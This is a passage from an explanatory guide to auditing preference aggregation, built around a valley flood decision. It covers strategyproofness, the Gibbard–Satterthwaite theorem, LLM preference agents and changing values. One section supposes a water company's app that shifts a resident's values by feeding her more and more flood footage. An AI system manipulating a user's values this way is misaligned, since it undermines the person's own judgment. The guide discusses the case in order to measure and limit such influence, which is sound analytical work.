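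The analyst should also compare each group's error with its members' own consistency. In Park's study, accuracy differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, but the groups' consistency differed by just as much. A larger error for one group may therefore mean that its members' views are less settled. If the groups live in different countries, the analyst needs to check measurement invariance.

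### Changing the method

To test sensitivity, the analyst should recalculate the winner using every form, unit and aggregation rule that seems defensible, and again after adding near-duplicates of the options. A result that holds under nine methods out of ten isn't necessarily 90 per cent likely to be right, because several of the methods may share a flaw. Finding out why the tenth method gives a different result is more useful than counting how many agree.

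The choice of rule can matter less in practice than theorems suggest. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an accident. They found that following a randomly chosen person lost a limited share of the highest possible total welfare. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favour of an option but disagreed about how much they counted. The rule is likely to matter more in the valley, where Ana and Chloe want opposite outcomes.

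### Asking people whether the entry is theirs

The person an entry describes is often the best judge of its accuracy. *Value Faces* (2026) infers people's values from their private conversations and checks the results against participants' own reports, on the grounds that outsiders lack the history needed to interpret the conversations.

But people can approve of an entry that predicts them badly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Participants corrected a description of themselves, tried out the agent and revised it. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, yet the agents' answers to new questions matched participants' own answers only some of the time. The agents always took a side, even though participants sometimes didn't. On a proposal to charge electric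 cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the owner against.

Fell suggests several reasons for this misplaced trust. People tend to see general descriptions as personal, and they want something they helped make to succeed. The participants had also seen only the test questions on which they had just improved the agent. Some changed their own view to match the agent's, which made the agent look more accurate.

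The analyst can reduce these problems by asking Chloe to answer new questions before she sees the entry's predictions. The analyst could also show her three unlabelled entries and ask which one is hers. If many residents take this test and only about a third choose correctly, the entries are too vague to identify anyone.

### When people have a reason to exaggerate

People may answer differently once they know how the council will use their answers, for example if three residents score the dam and the wetland out of 10 and the option with the higher total wins.

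| | Honest scores (dam, wetland) | Only Ana exaggerates | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 7 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Ben | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Chloe | 8, 3 | 8, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Total | **17**, 16 | 13, **19** | 10, **20** |

Ana gets the wetland by exaggerating. Once everyone does the same, the scores show only that two people prefer the wetland and one prefers the dam. They no longer show how strong those preferences are, which is what the council wanted the scores for.

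Asking for rankings instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting them. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of every voting rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided at least three options can win and the rule doesn't always follow the same person. The situations where misreporting helps may be rare, and a voter may not know enough to recognise them.

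A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing ways of training AI systems on several people's comparisons are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

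Making a training method strategyproof can lower average welfare. With k people, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the highest possible average welfare in the worst case, which is 1 per cent for 100 people. This is because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method has to follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. A method that follows a person chosen at random is also strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it too can do extremely badly if a few people care intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

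Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the median of people's estimated weights and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. In the earlier example, five residents gave nature weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If the last resident claims a weight of 1, the mean rises from 0.34 to 0.36 but the median stays at 0.2. Under certain assumptions, people gain little by lying to this method, and it approaches the best result as the number of people and answers grows. One assumption is that the system can adjust each feature of the outcome independently. That isn't true in the valley, where the council can't have both the dam's safety and the wetland's wildlife.

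*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists other defences, such as rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count and asking for richer information than a single comparison. The analyst can also replace one resident's entry at a time with its most extreme version. If a single replacement changes the winner, the analyst should compare that resident's answers with choices they made before the council announced its plans.

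### When a correct entry goes out of date

An entry can pass every test and later become wrong because the person's values change. The analyst should therefore date each entry, keep the old versions, and ask the person again after events such as a flood or the birth of a child.

Knowing what to do is harder when a system changes the people it serves. Suppose the water company's app learns that Ana worries about floods and shows her more and more flood footage. Over a year, her weight on safety rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the app now fits her values better, partly because it changed them.

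*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. All eight either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious. For example, a system could be allowed to act only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that this system would probably do nothing most of the time.

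They argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. They propose five, which suggest questions about Ana:

- **Coherence.** Does her new weight fit her long-term commitments, or does it leave her in conflict with herself?
- **Later endorsement.** When she looks back on the year, does she approve of how it went?
- **Bounded influence.** How far and how fast did the app move her, compared with what would have happened otherwise?
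- **Factual accuracy.** Did her beliefs about floods become more accurate, or at least no less so?
- **Open options.** If it is unclear what she wants, can she still change course?

A comparison group can help test for bounded influence by showing how much of a change in values is due to the app. If the average weight on safety rose by 0.05 among residents randomly chosen to go without the app and by 0.20 among its users, the app added about 0.15. That number alone doesn't show whether the change was growth or manipulation, because a good teacher might have the same effect.

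Later endorsement is weak evidence by itself, because successful manipulation also changes the person giving the endorsement. A better test is to tell Ana how the app selected its footage, give her accurate flood statistics and ask again. If her weight falls back to 0.5, the change probably depended on a false impression. If it stays at 0.7, and she would have agreed beforehand to learn about floods this way, growth is more likely.

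Kanwal and Tran offer a framework but haven't tested it. They leave open how to measure each limit and how strict to make it. They also acknowledge that limiting influence can be harmful when someone's existing values come from addiction or discrimination.

### Auditing the valley

For the audit, the analyst can use Ana's and Chloe's utilities from the earlier example of putting people on one scale, and Ben's scores from before the offer for his house. Ben's weight on safety was between 0.4 and 0.7, and the rest was on nature. Suppose he scores relocation 6 for safety and 2 for nature.

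According to these entries, all three residents prefer the wetland to relocation. Ana and Ben also prefer it to doing nothing, while Chloe is indifferent between the two. Any rule that respects the Pareto principle will rank the wetland above relocation, and any rule that favours changes that help some people and harm nobody will rank it above doing nothing.

The choice between the dam and the wetland depends on Ben:

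| Method | The dam wins if Ben's weight on safety is above |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.56 |
| Sum of utilities, everyone's range equal | 0.59 |
| Sum of utilities, everyone's variance equal | 0.54 |
| The same, with a second, near-identical dam on the list | 0.58 |

These methods disagree only when Ben's weight is between 0.54 and 0.59, while his own range is six times as wide. So the analyst would learn more from talking to Ben again than from arguing further about which of these methods is best. The Borda count is an exception, because it favours the wetland when Ben does but gives a tie when he prefers the dam.

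All these methods are meant to give residents an equal say. If the council decides that Chloe's possible loss of her home should count for more, the result can change. With everyone's utilities scaled to equal ranges, doubling Chloe's makes the dam win at every weight Ben accepts, while doubling Ana's makes the wetland win at all of them.

| Conclusion | Does it survive a change of method? | What could still overturn it |
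|---|---|---|
| The wetland is better than doing nothing | Yes | Evidence that the wetland wouldn't reduce flooding |
| The wetland is better than relocation | Yes, on these entries | The offer for Ben's house, or a change in Chloe's slight preference for the wetland |
| The dam is better than the wetland, or the reverse | No | Ben's weight on safety, or a decision to give Chloe's or Ana's losses extra weight |
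| The water company gives residents' losses less than a tenth of the weight it gives its own | No | Evidence that the directors didn't believe the flood forecasts |

The offer for Ben's house shows why the entries need dates. Once he ranks relocation first, the residents no longer unanimously prefer the wetland to relocation. A majority still prefers the wetland, but relocation had the highest total on the common scale used earlier. The analyst should also ask Chloe again about relocation, because her choice between staying and moving was unsettled when the analyst tried to combine her fear of floods with her attachment to her home.
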